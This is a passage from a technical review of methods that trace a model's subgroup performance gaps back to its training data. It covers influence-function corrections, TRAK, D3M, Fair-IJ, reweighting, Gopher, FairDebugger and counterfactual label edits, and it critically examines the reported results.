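| 3 | −2.40 | −1.68 | −1.96 |
| 4 | −3.20 | −1.92 | −1.78 |

B's loss starts at 2, so it cannot fall by 2.40 or 3.20. Removing the fourth 9 raises B's loss, because the prediction drops from 3.29 to 2.33, which is further below B's outcome than 3.29 was above it.

The sum has two errors, which act in opposite directions. First, it understates how far the parameters move. It predicts that removing all four 9s will lower the mean by 1.6, but the mean falls by 2.67 because each remaining example counts for more as others are removed. Second, it assumes that B's loss keeps falling at its initial rate, although the curve flattens as the prediction approaches 3. With one or two removals, the errors nearly cancel.

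Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a correction for the understated movement in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from logistic regressions on image, text and audio data, refitted the models, and found that summed influences typically underestimated the effect. The underestimate is worst when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. Their correction divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how strongly it determines the model's fit to that same example. The corrected estimates were close to the refitted results. Since unusual examples tend to have high leverage, uncorrected estimates are probably least accurate for rare and mislabelled examples, which matter most for a subgroup repair. But the correction accounts only for each example's own effect on the curvature.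 In the invented case, where h is 0.1 for every example, the corrected fall in the mean would be 1.78, still well short of 2.67.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for the curvature of the target loss instead. If uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ is an example's estimated pull on the parameters and u_S is the total for a set S, they add the term

(1/2n²) u_Sᵀ H_B u_S

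where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of L_B. Multiplied out, this is a sum over pairs of examples. A pair that moves the model in similar directions makes a positive contribution, which reduces the estimated benefit of removing both. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other. Their estimates matched the ranking of real retraining effects much better than plain sums did, on six combinations of dataset and model. Gopher also uses second-order estimates when it removes whole subsets.

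Redundancy is also a problem when developers select data by score, because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another and together add less than their individual scores imply. When Heo and colleagues chose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, selection by standard influence scores did worse than random selection, while selection with the interaction term beat the earlier methods on five of seven tasks.

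### How accurate the estimates are for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. *IMU* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Basu and colleagues, which found that influence estimates were often unreliable and that their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation.

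According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), influence functions in neural networks approximate the effect of starting from the finished model and raising its loss on the removed example, while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. This is part of the difficulty, because real retraining starts from scratch and may produce a different model. Averaging the estimates over several separately trained models reduces this error.

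Researchers usually test these estimates by removing many random subsets, retraining without each one, and correlating the predicted losses with the real ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% subsets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and retrained an image classifier. Existing methods had an average rank correlation of 0.25 with the true losses. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run instead of using the formula above, reached 0.96. On a language model with two billion parameters, it reached 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

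This shows that the effects of removing data can be predictable even in large networks, and that the older approximations were at fault. It comes with two conditions. The training procedure has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples have well-behaved effects, and many standard procedures need adjusting to achieve this. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data. They predicted how one particular model would have turned out, whereas a developer who plans to retrain wants to know the average over runs. Without a fixed seed, the error has a part that no estimate can remove:

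expected squared error = (estimate − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

They suggest averaging MAGIC's estimates over several seeds to predict the average outcome.

Variation between runs is especially troublesome for single examples because their effects are so small. To measure the effects of removing just 50 examples from a small language model's training data, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models, with one full model and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 seeds.

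Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples with the highest scores are the ones that taught the model a given grammatical pattern or fact. They trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that contained it. For the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

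The share reached 86% for one pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", it was at most 30% in the model trained on the most text, although simple word matching found the right sentences every time. Models trained on less text did considerably better on reflexives. For facts, the share was at most 35%. On the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, though many of these sentences may still have helped. The method that left out the Hessian was consistently the weakest.

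These tests used one seed per model, and none of them was about performance gaps. They are still a reason to be cautious about treating the top-ranked training examples as causes. A repair does not need each estimate to be as accurate, because developers average the estimates over all of a subgroup's test cases, which cancels some of the noise. They also retrain the model at the end, so they can see whether the repair worked even if they cannot trust every score.

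### Linear datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel predicts a model's output on a test case directly from the list of examples in the training set. The linear kind gives each training example i a coefficient τ(z)ᵢ for test case z and adds up the coefficients of the examples that are present:

predicted output on z = sum of τ(z)ᵢ over all i in the training set

The output is usually the margin log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The margin is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 2.2 at p = 0.9. A negative coefficient means that the example pushes the model away from the right answer on z.

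The direct way to find the coefficients is to train many models on random subsets and fit a regression of the margin on which examples were present. This needs a great many models. TRAK is a cheaper approximation, which treats the network as if it were linear in its parameters near their trained values. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, explain that this makes it possible to borrow the known formula for removing an example from a linear classifier. TRAK has five steps:

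1. Train a model.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to every parameter, for each training example and each test case.
3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. The result, g, is a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another.
4. Calculate each coefficient as τ(z)ᵢ = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ g(zⱼ)g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ)(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to training example i's own label.
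5. Repeat with other trained models and average the coefficients.

The formula in step 4 has the same structure as the influence function, but uses a sum of gradient products in place of the Hessian. The factor 1 − pᵢ shrinks the coefficient of an example the model already fits confidently. Without shortened gradients, a network with 11 million parameters would need a matrix with more than 100 trillion entries.

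Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with baselines that included TRAK, so TRAK may be inaccurate for a single model. Averaging over many models makes TRAK better suited to predicting the average result of retraining. But a linear datamodel adds up the effects of individual examples, so it cannot represent redundancy between them.

### D3M: removing examples that harm the worst groups

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, uses TRAK to choose which examples to remove. Its method, D3M, needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training set. It defines groups by attribute and label together, such as old women and young women when the task is to recognise age.

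1. Compute TRAK coefficients for every validation case. Averaging them within a group g gives τ(g)ᵢ, the estimated effect of training example i on that group's margin. Jain and colleagues average over 100 models, each trained on half the data.
2. Combine these group coefficients into one alignment score for each training example, with more weight on groups where the original model has a higher loss.
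3. Remove every training example with a negative score.
4. Retrain the model on the rest.

The alignment score is

Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(βℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(βℓ_g)

where ℓ_g is the original model's loss on group g and β is set to 1. Suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Since exp(0.2) is 1.22 and exp(1.2) is 3.32, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. A training example with effects of +0.05 on the first group and −0.04 on the second has a score of

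0.27 × 0.05 − 0.73 × 0.04 = −0.016

so D3M removes it. With β = 0, both groups would have equal weight, the score would be +0.005, and the example would stay. A very large β would take only the worst group into account, which is risky when the model does badly on several.

The score is a weighted average of the groups' performance, not the difference between them. An example that helps the better-served group and has no effect on the other gets a positive score and stays in the training data. This makes levelling down less likely than with a score that targets the gap.

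Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four tasks in which an attribute correlates with the label. CelebA-Blond is the hair-colour task that Idrissi and colleagues used to test balancing, and CelebA-Age asks whether the person in a photograph is young. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
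| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Reweighting groups | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

(The paper's appendix gives 75.5% instead of 76.0% for D3M on MultiNLI.)

D3M's gains over ordinary training are large, up to 44 points, but they depend on a weak baseline. Idrissi and colleagues used pretrained networks and chose settings by worst-group accuracy, and their ordinary training scored 34 points higher than that baseline on CelebA-Blond and 28 points higher on Waterbirds. Reweighting is a fairer comparison, because Jain and colleagues ran it themselves. D3M gains 1.6 points over reweighting on CelebA-Blond, 6.0 on Waterbirds and 7.6 on MultiNLI, but nothing on CelebA-Age. Its main practical advantage may be that it needs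 no group labels for the training data.

D3M also keeps more of the data than balancing by subsampling. CelebA-Age has about 40,000 images of young women and old men and 10,000 of young men and old women. Balancing the groups would discard 30,000 images, whereas D3M came close to its best result after removing about 10,000. Jain and colleagues found that D3M did better than removing the same number of images at random, either from the whole dataset or from only the majority groups, so which images it removes must matter, not just how many or from which group.

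Removing 10,000 of 50,000 images is a far larger change than the 1% or 5% removed in the tests of influence estimates, so the sum of the coefficients is unlikely to predict the result accurately. Jain and colleagues found that removing every example with a negative score removes slightly too many. Redundancy would lead to this result, because later removals help less than their scores imply. Trying several cutoffs and retraining for each would avoid the problem.

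The improvement on CelebA-Age also came with lower accuracy for at least one other group. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 78.0% to 81.1%, a gain of 12.4 points summed over the groups. The group that had been worst gained at least 18.9 points, so the other three together must have lost at least 6.5. That seems a reasonable trade, but worst-group accuracy alone would not show the loss.

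### What the removed examples have in common

CelebA also labels many other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses, which Jain and colleagues used to look for descriptions of the images that D3M flagged. They calculated the average alignment score for each combination of age label and attribute. The averages were lowest for people labelled young with grey or blond hair, and for people labelled old with a five o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. When they looked at random images from these subpopulations, many appeared to have labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey.

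They then removed all five subpopulations, including the images with positive scores, and retrained. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, compared with 75.6% for D3M. Removing the subpopulations therefore achieved about three fifths of D3M's gain, using five descriptions that a person can read and check.

The experiment can't establish that wrong labels caused the gap. People with a five o'clock shadow or sideburns are nearly all men, so removing the old ones mostly removes old men, one of the two majority groups. That weakens the correlation between age and sex whether or not the labels are right. A useful control would remove the same number of randomly chosen old men and young women. Correcting the labels and keeping the images would test more directly whether the errors matter.

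### AUTO-D3M: finding the groups as well

D3M still requires someone to know which groups to look at. AUTO-D3M tries to find them, on the assumption that a coherent subpopulation relies on different training examples from everyone else. For each class it works as follows:

1. Stack the validation cases' TRAK coefficients into a matrix, with one row per case and one column per training example.
2. Find the matrix's top principal component, the direction along which the rows differ most.
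3. Project each case onto this direction and split the cases into two groups, with 35% of them in the group where the model does worse.
4. Run D3M with these two groups in place of labelled ones.

AUTO-D3M did as well as D3M on CelebA-Age and reached most of D3M's accuracy on the other tasks. But the MultiNLI figure should not count as automatic discovery, because Jain and colleagues chose the component for that task by inspection. They picked one that separated sentences with negation from those without, which they could do only because they already knew that negation was the misleading attribute.

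ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is a better test because it has no group labels. Jain and colleagues studied seven classes and examined the images at either end of the top component. For the tench, a fish, the component separated photographs with a person from those without, and for cauliflowers it separated cooked from raw. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the four classes with detailed results. For D3M, the researchers assigned the validation images to groups by hand after seeing which images the component separated.

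| Class | Difficult images | Ordinary training | D3M | AUTO-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Red coat | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Tench | Person present | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Cauliflower | Not cooked | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Strawberry | Not on a plate | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, which the researchers divided into two groups by hand. With 25 images in a group and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 10 points. The results for red wolves, cauliflowers and strawberries are encouraging, but AUTO-D3M's gain of 1.9 points on the tench could easily be due to chance. The default cutoff also removed too many images here, so Jain and colleagues used held-out data to search for the best number to remove.

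### Fair-IJ: dropping examples without retraining

Sattigeri and colleagues went further by also skipping the retraining. Their method, Fair-IJ, starts from a trained classifier and estimates how much each training example affects a fairness measure, such as the gap in statistical parity. Counts of positive decisions have no usable gradient, so Fair-IJ uses the difference between the subgroups' average predicted scores. It then ranks the examples that widen the gap, estimates how removing the top k would shift the model's parameters, and applies those shifts directly to the model. k is set to the value that gives the smallest gap on validation data.

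On the Adult census data, Fair-IJ reduced the parity gap between women and men from 0.18 to 0.01. On a task of predicting public health insurance, it reduced the gap between Black and White people from 0.22 to 0.01. On CivilComments, it reduced the gap for comments mentioning Muslims from 0.17 to 0.03.

The method also worked on BERT, a pretrained language model, with a small classifier on top. The parity gap fell from 0.246 to 0.011, while balanced accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier was not much use before or after. A classifier that barely separates toxic comments from harmless ones can equalise its positive decisions between groups without losing much accuracy.

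Fair-IJ is useful when retraining would take too much compute, but its results are weak evidence about the training data. Sattigeri and colleagues expect the linear approximation to get worse as more examples are removed, and they found that removing only the most influential examples worked better than removing all those estimated to be harmful. They also estimate the Hessian only up to an unknown scaling factor, and choose the factor that gives the smallest validation gap. Because this factor sets the size of the parameter change, the edit may move the model much further than retraining without those k examples would. If so, the examples don't account for all of the reduction in the gap. Retraining without them would show how much of the improvement comes from the data. The edit also targets statistical parity, so even if it succeeds, it might not make the classifier more accurate for anyone.

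### Reweighting instead of removing

Removal is an all-or-nothing decision, made once from one set of estimates. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, adjust the weights of examples gradually and refit the model after each adjustment. They train the whole network on most of the training data, freeze everything except the last layer, and then use the examples they held back, often about a tenth of the total:

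1. Fit the last layer to the held-back examples, with equal weights at first.
2. Measure the loss of each group in a small target set that has group labels.
3. Calculate the influence of every held-back example on each group's loss, and combine the results with more weight on the groups with high loss.
4. Raise the weights of the examples that help and lower the weights of those that harm.
5. Refit the last layer and repeat.

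This avoids most of the problems with influence functions in neural networks. With suitable regularisation, the last layer's loss has a single minimum, so the formula gives the exact effect of a small change in an example's weight. The Hessian is also small enough to compute. The method refits the layer and recalculates the influences after each step, so errors from larger steps do not accumulate. Qiao and colleagues compared the method with a version that leaves out the Hessian, and with retraining the last layer on group-balanced data. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

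| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Balanced last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| Influence reweighting, no Hessian | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Influence reweighting | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Performance drops by 3.1 points on average without the Hessian, which is good evidence that this middle factor of the influence function matters. The method beats simple balancing by only 1 point on average. That advantage comes from the two text datasets, and balancing did slightly better on CelebA.

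Small groups gained weight overall, but the best models did not weight the groups equally, and the learned weights varied widely within each group. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the held-back examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the mislabelled examples from small groups ended up with weights near zero. Balancing by group would have given those examples extra weight. The method lowers average accuracy, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge, and it needs a separate validation set because the weights can overfit the target set.

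*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) again estimates all the influences once, but then retrains the model with new weights on the training examples. It adds up each example's influence on the loss of everyone in the unprivileged subgroup, and does the same for the privileged subgroup. One version of the method lowers by the same amount the weight of every example that harms the unprivileged subgroup and helps the privileged one. The other version gives a separate weight to each example that favours the privileged subgroup on balance, changing the weights as little as possible while keeping the predicted unfairness and the predicted overall loss within set limits.

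They tested the method on seven datasets and four fairness measures, including the gap in error rates. (Their "equality of opportunity" measure compares false alarms, whereas Hardt and colleagues' definition compares missed positives.) With logistic regression, the version with individual weights reduced unfairness by more than half in 19 of the 28 combinations, and the gap in error rates fell by 61% on average. Overall accuracy rose on four datasets, fell on two and stayed the same on one.

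The results varied more across datasets with a neural network. The gap in error rates fell from 13.6 to 4.1 points on a German credit dataset, but only from 11.5 to 11.3 on Adult and from 7.5 to 7.1 on a survey of medical expenditure.

The individual weights have a flaw that might contribute to such uneven results. The method adds up influences instead of averaging them, so the larger subgroup gets a larger total. Suppose there are 900 privileged and 100 unprivileged people, and removing an example would raise everyone's loss by 0.001. The totals are 0.9 and 0.1, so the example seems to favour the privileged subgroup, although it helps everybody equally. Lowering its weight would make both subgroups worse off. Dividing each total by the size of the subgroup would fix the flaw.

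For neural networks, both reweighting methods calculate influence only through the last layer. This could miss much of an example's effect, since Alloula and colleagues found that a subgroup's share of the data often mattered much more when training updated the whole network. An example can therefore strongly affect the features a network learns and still have an estimated influence close to zero.

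## Tracing a gap to describable subsets, labels and feature values in the training data

Developers can use influence scores to choose which training examples to remove, but the scores don't show what those examples have in common. Jain and colleagues had to work that out afterwards by comparing their scores with CelebA's other attribute labels. Gopher, the system built by Pradhan and colleagues, instead searches for patterns, which are short, readable conditions such as "female and under 45". It estimates how much fairer the model would be without the training examples that match each pattern. Someone who knows the data can then check whether those examples are wrong, unrepresentative or accurate.

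Gopher works with three fairness measures: statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity, which requires equal precision across subgroups. Pradhan and colleagues report their main results for statistical parity, which doesn't depend on whether decisions are correct. A pattern that explains most of the unfairness in those results may therefore have little to do with a gap in accuracy.

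### Causal responsibility

Let F(D) be the unfairness of a model trained on dataset D, measured on test data. The causal responsibility of a subset S is the share of the unfairness that disappears when developers remove S and retrain:

causal responsibility of S = [F(D) − F(D without S)] / F(D)

If the gap in positive decisions falls from 20 points to 9, the responsibility is 0.55. Pradhan and colleagues call S a "root cause" if removing it reduces the unfairness without reversing its direction.

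This is a loose definition of a cause. Suppose a bank's training data contain 600 older customers, 75% of them with good credit, and 400 younger customers, 65% of them with good credit. Removing any 50 older customers with good credit narrows the gap in the labels from 10 percentage points to 7.7. If the model's decisions follow the labels, those 50 people count as a root cause under the definition, even if their records are all correct.

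Removing more data tends to have a larger effect, and a model trained on no data would be fair only because it guesses. Gopher therefore ranks patterns by "interestingness", which is a pattern's responsibility divided by its support (the share of the training data that matches it).

### Searching for patterns

Retraining for every possible pattern would take too long, so Gopher estimates responsibility with influence functions. Summing the influences of individual examples understates the effect of removing them together. Gopher's second-order estimate corrects for this by accounting for how many examples remain and for any difference between the removed examples' loss curvature and the average. When all four 9s are removed in the previous section's ten-outcome example, this estimate exactly matches the true fall in the mean, 2.67.

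However, Gopher then multiplies the movement by the slope of the fairness measure, as if the measure were a straight line. In the same example, this would predict that subgroup B's loss falls by 5.33. The true fall is 1.78, and the simple sum predicts 3.20, so correcting only one of two opposing errors makes the estimate worse. Real fairness measures may curve less than this. Pradhan and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with actual retraining on a German credit dataset, and the second-order estimates were closer to the retrained results than the sums were.

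The search builds long patterns from short ones:

1. List every single condition, such as "age at least 45", and drop those that match too little of the data (usually under 5%).
2. Estimate the responsibility of each remaining pattern.
3. Merge pairs of patterns that differ in one condition. Keep the merged pattern if it matches enough data and has a higher estimated responsibility than either of the patterns it came from.
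4. Repeat until no new patterns survive.
5. Sort the survivors by interestingness, skipping any that overlap too much with one already chosen.

Dropping rare patterns in step 1 loses nothing, because adding a condition can only make a pattern rarer. The rule in step 3 is riskier. A merged pattern that has 90% of the original's effect with a tenth of the data would be nine times as interesting, but Gopher discards it because its total effect is smaller.

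On the German data, the search considered 29 candidates when it allowed one condition and 62,955 when it allowed six, which took about 25 minutes. Pradhan and colleagues then removed the data matching the top patterns and retrained the model, so the removal effects they report are measured rather than estimated.

### What Gopher found

The German data describe 1,000 bank customers, and the task is to predict whether each is a good credit risk. A logistic regression favoured older customers. Gopher's top pattern was women aged 45 or over. They made up 5% of the training data, and removing them reduced the unfairness by 55.2%. The second pattern was men aged 45 or over who had duly paid back all their credits. They made up 6.25% of the data, and removing them reduced the unfairness by 35.8%.

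Pradhan and colleagues suggest that these records may contain errors, because most of the older people in them had the label "low risk". But correct records would show the same pattern if older customers do repay more often. As in the bank example, removing members of the favoured subgroup who have the favourable label narrows a statistical parity gap almost automatically. It is still informative that 5% of the data accounts for more than half of the gap.

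Another test used data on 72,548 police stops in New York to predict whether officers frisked the person they stopped. The top pattern matched 16.9% of the data and accounted for 25.6% of the racial gap. The top patterns matched people from the protected group who were frisked and people from the privileged group who were not.

As a baseline, Pradhan and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the influence scores of individual examples and read patterns off its branches. The tree's patterns on the German data depended on which software library was used to train the model. But on the police data, its best pattern accounted for 27% of the gap with 13.2% of the data, a larger share of the gap with less data than Gopher's best pattern. Gopher's advantage is therefore less consistent than the German results suggest.

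Planting a known cause is the best test of whether such a search can find one. Pradhan and colleagues added poisoned examples designed to make a model less fair. A standard outlier detector found none of them, because they resembled the real data. When the researchers grouped the training data into clusters and ranked the clusters by second-order influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the poisoned examples. This result supports the influence estimates more than the pattern search, since the clusters had no readable descriptions.

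### Household income in the Adult data

Gopher's main example uses the Adult census data. According to Pradhan and colleagues, the dataset records the whole household's income for each married person. It contains more married men than married women, so these household incomes are recorded mostly for men. A model trained on the data learns to associate being a married man with a high income.

This account fits one of Gopher's patterns well, which describes husbands who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. A part-time employee with a high recorded income may well have a partner who earns much of it. A developer who sees this pattern can ask specifically how the census recorded income.

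The results for a neural network trained on Adult are weaker. The top three patterns each covered 6% to 8% of the data and accounted for 12.0%, 11.0% and 6.0% of the gap between women and men. Removing everyone who is married, about 47% of the data, eliminated almost all of the gap. The pattern "married" did not make the top three, which Pradhan and colleagues attribute to its low interestingness.

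Another probable reason Gopher missed "married", the pattern closest to the known problem, is that it estimated the pattern's effect poorly. By Pradhan and colleagues' own figures, if "married" accounts for nearly all of the gap, its interestingness is about 1/0.47, or 2.1. The true scores of the top three patterns are 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8, so "married" should have come first. But Gopher ranks patterns by their estimated effects, and Pradhan and colleagues found that the estimates for this network were far too low. A developer using a neural network could guard against this by retraining it without the data that match each single condition in turn, since there are few such conditions.

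Even the result for "married" doesn't prove that household reporting caused the gap. Removing all married people would also shrink it if married men really did earn more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to replace household incomes with personal ones and retrain, which requires information that Adult doesn't contain.

### One edit for a whole subset

Removing a subset discards everything about it, although perhaps only one feature is at fault. Gopher can therefore also look for a uniform edit, which makes the same change to every example in the subset, such as adding eight hours to everyone's working week. It approximates retraining by a single training step of size η:

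estimated change in unfairness = −(η/n) × ∇F · (sum of the loss gradients over the edited data)

Here ∇F is the gradient of the unfairness with respect to the model's parameters. Gopher adjusts the edit in small steps to maximize the estimated fall in unfairness. Whenever the edit produces an impossible value, Gopher replaces that value with the nearest possible one.

The table compares removing each of the top three patterns with editing it. The removal figures come from actual retraining. For the edits, Pradhan and colleagues report only "the change in bias resulting from the update".

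| Dataset | Share of training data | Reduction after removal | Reduction after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 5.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| German credit | 6.3% | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| German credit | 5.1% | 14.8% | 5.4% |
| Adult | 9.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Adult | 14.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| Adult | 7.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Police stops | 16.9% | 25.6% | 14.3% |
| Police stops | 13.0% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
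| Police stops | 7.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |

Editing did better than removal for three of the nine patterns. The first edit to the Adult data changed low-income people from unmarried to married, which weakened the link between marriage and high income. Its success is consistent with the household-income explanation.

An edit can reduce unfairness without making the data more accurate. In one pattern in the police data, officers did not frisk White people who seemed to be "casing a victim", or studying someone as a possible target. The edit marked these people as not casing a victim. This narrowed the gap more than removing the records did, but it also erased evidence that officers had been lenient. Pradhan and colleagues call these stops "a clear case of discrimination". Gopher's edits are more useful as clues about which features matter than as corrections to the data.

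The German edits often changed age, the attribute that defines the subgroups. A companion paper, *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher* (Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022), describes an edit that turns women under 45 into men of 45 or over and reduces the gap from 19.6 to 11.4 points. This 42% reduction matches the first German edit in the table, but the main paper gives the pattern as women aged 45 or over. One of the descriptions may be a mistake, which matters because the method's purpose is to produce readable descriptions.

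### FairDebugger: patterns for random forests

Gopher only works for models with a smooth loss. This rules out random forests, because their decision trees split the data at thresholds and so have no gradient. *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) introduced FairDebugger, which keeps the pattern search but replaces influence functions with machine unlearning. Unlearning removes the effect of certain training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

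FairDebugger uses a type of forest designed to remove training examples without retraining from scratch. The splits near the top of each tree are random, so they rarely need to change when examples are removed. Each lower split stores statistics about the data that passed through it and a few alternative thresholds. When examples are removed, the forest updates these statistics and rebuilds only the branches whose splits are no longer valid.

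Surve and Pradhan compared unlearning with retraining for 1,000 random subsets of the German data and 1,000 subsets defined by patterns. The two methods gave similar results for most subsets, and they conclude that unlearning preserves fairness even for large subsets. Elsewhere, however, they put the error at up to 25% in either direction for subsets with 5% to 15% of the data, a range that includes all the patterns they report.

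The table shows the top pattern for each dataset and measure. Equalised odds requires equal rates of both missed positives and false alarms.

| Dataset | Measure | Pattern removed | Share of data | Reduction in unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Statistical parity | Overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| German credit | Predictive parity | Older, managerial or highly qualified job | 10.0% | 25.3% |
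| German credit | Equalised odds | Large loan, overdrawn account | 6.4% | 100% |
| Adult | Statistical parity | Men with a bachelor's degree | 11.7% | 51.9% |
| Adult | Predictive parity | Women with a bachelor's degree | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Adult | Equalised odds | Married, executive or managerial job | 7.9% | 95.9% |
| Police stops | All three | Women | 6.5% | 100% |

The patterns for different measures have little in common on the German data, so an explanation of one kind of unfairness may not apply to another. The Adult result for equalised odds fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their model missed far more high earners among female managers than among male managers.

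On the German data, the top five patterns for statistical parity each removed between 90% and 98% of the gap. They include people with bank instalment plans and no guarantor, and women who rent their homes. These reductions are hard to accept as explanations because they add up to 468%, and the five patterns cannot all be the main cause of the gap.

A simpler explanation is chance, because the test set is small. The percentages in the paper imply about 800 training cases and 200 test cases, and about 82 of the test cases would be younger people. Changing the decision for one of them would move the gap by 1.2 points, so about eight changes could close the gap of about 10 points. A search through hundreds of patterns is likely to find several that do this by luck. Testing the chosen patterns on fresh data would show how much of the reduction is real.

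The police result is also strange, because removing all women from the training data eliminated the racial gap on all three measures, although sex and race are separate attributes. One possible explanation is that the new forest makes the same prediction for nearly everyone, which would leave little or no gap in statistical parity or equalised odds. Counting how many people it predicts officers will frisk would help test this. Surve and Pradhan point instead to changes in feature importance, such as sex becoming 100% less important. But sex cannot matter to a model trained only on men, so this change doesn't explain why the racial gap disappeared.

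### Changing an example's group, label or features

Developers may also want to know what would have happened if an example had been different. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate how a model's unfairness would change if a training example had come from another subgroup, carried another label or had other features. If z is the original example and z′ the altered one, the influence function becomes

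estimated change in unfairness = (1/n) ∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z′)]

which is the effect of removing z and adding z′. Removal alone is the special case with no z′.

The difficult part is deciding what z′ should look like. A woman's loan application would not be the same in every other respect if she were a man, since her job history and income might also differ. Yao and Liu approximate these differences in three steps:

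1. Divide the training data by the attribute in question.
2. Train a neural network to turn one subgroup's cases into cases that a second network cannot distinguish from the other subgroup's, with a penalty for changing them more than necessary.
3. Use the original model to predict the altered case's label.

They stress that this is a practical approximation, not causal inference. The network learns how the subgroups differ on average, whatever the cause. Step 3 also takes labels from the model being investigated for unfairness, so some of that model's bias may carry over into the altered data.

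Yao and Liu then replaced the highest-scoring examples with their altered versions and actually retrained the model, ten times for each setting. They used Adult, CelebA, an artificial dataset and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all improved. Changing the group helped in most cases, especially with statistical parity. In a further test, they worsened an existing imbalance in Adult by adding many extra copies of high-earning men. Nearly all the examples the method then proposed to change were men's, so in this case it amounted to balancing the data.

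### Label errors as a cause

Changing labels worked well on the real datasets but not on the artificial one, whose labels were all correct. Yao and Liu suspected that label errors explained the difference. When they added label errors to the artificial data, changing labels became more effective. This is better evidence than the repair alone, because they changed the suspected cause and the repair's effect changed with it.

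A short calculation shows how label errors can create a gap. Suppose that a share e of subgroup B's positive cases have a negative label, while A's labels are all correct. A person in B with true risk r then has a recorded risk of

r × (1 − e)

If e is 0.2, everyone in B with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.625 has a recorded risk below 0.5. A classifier that fits the records perfectly and can tell the subgroups apart will predict negative for these people and positive for people in A with the same true risk. Collecting more data in the same way will not help, because the new labels will contain the same errors.

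If the test labels contain these errors too, accuracy and equal opportunity can both mislead. Statistical parity doesn't use test labels, which is one reason to look at it even when the aim is equal accuracy.

Yao and Liu also planted errors in Adult by flipping labels with a probability that depended on the person's subgroup. Their method flagged the flipped labels with high precision, and correcting them made the retrained model fairer. But a high score is not in itself evidence that a label is wrong. For a logistic regression, the gradient is ∇ℓ = (p − y)x, where p is the predicted risk, y the label and x the list of features. Changing a label from 0 to 1 gives

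∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z′) = (p − 0)x − (p − 1)x = x

The predicted risk cancels out, so the score doesn't depend on how far the original label was from the model's prediction. The score measures how much flipping the label would narrow the gap, and flipping a correct label can narrow it just as much. The method did well on the planted errors partly because Yao and Liu had chosen them to widen the gap. With real data, someone still has to check the flagged labels against another source, such as the original medical record or a second opinion.

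### Repairs that developers are allowed to make

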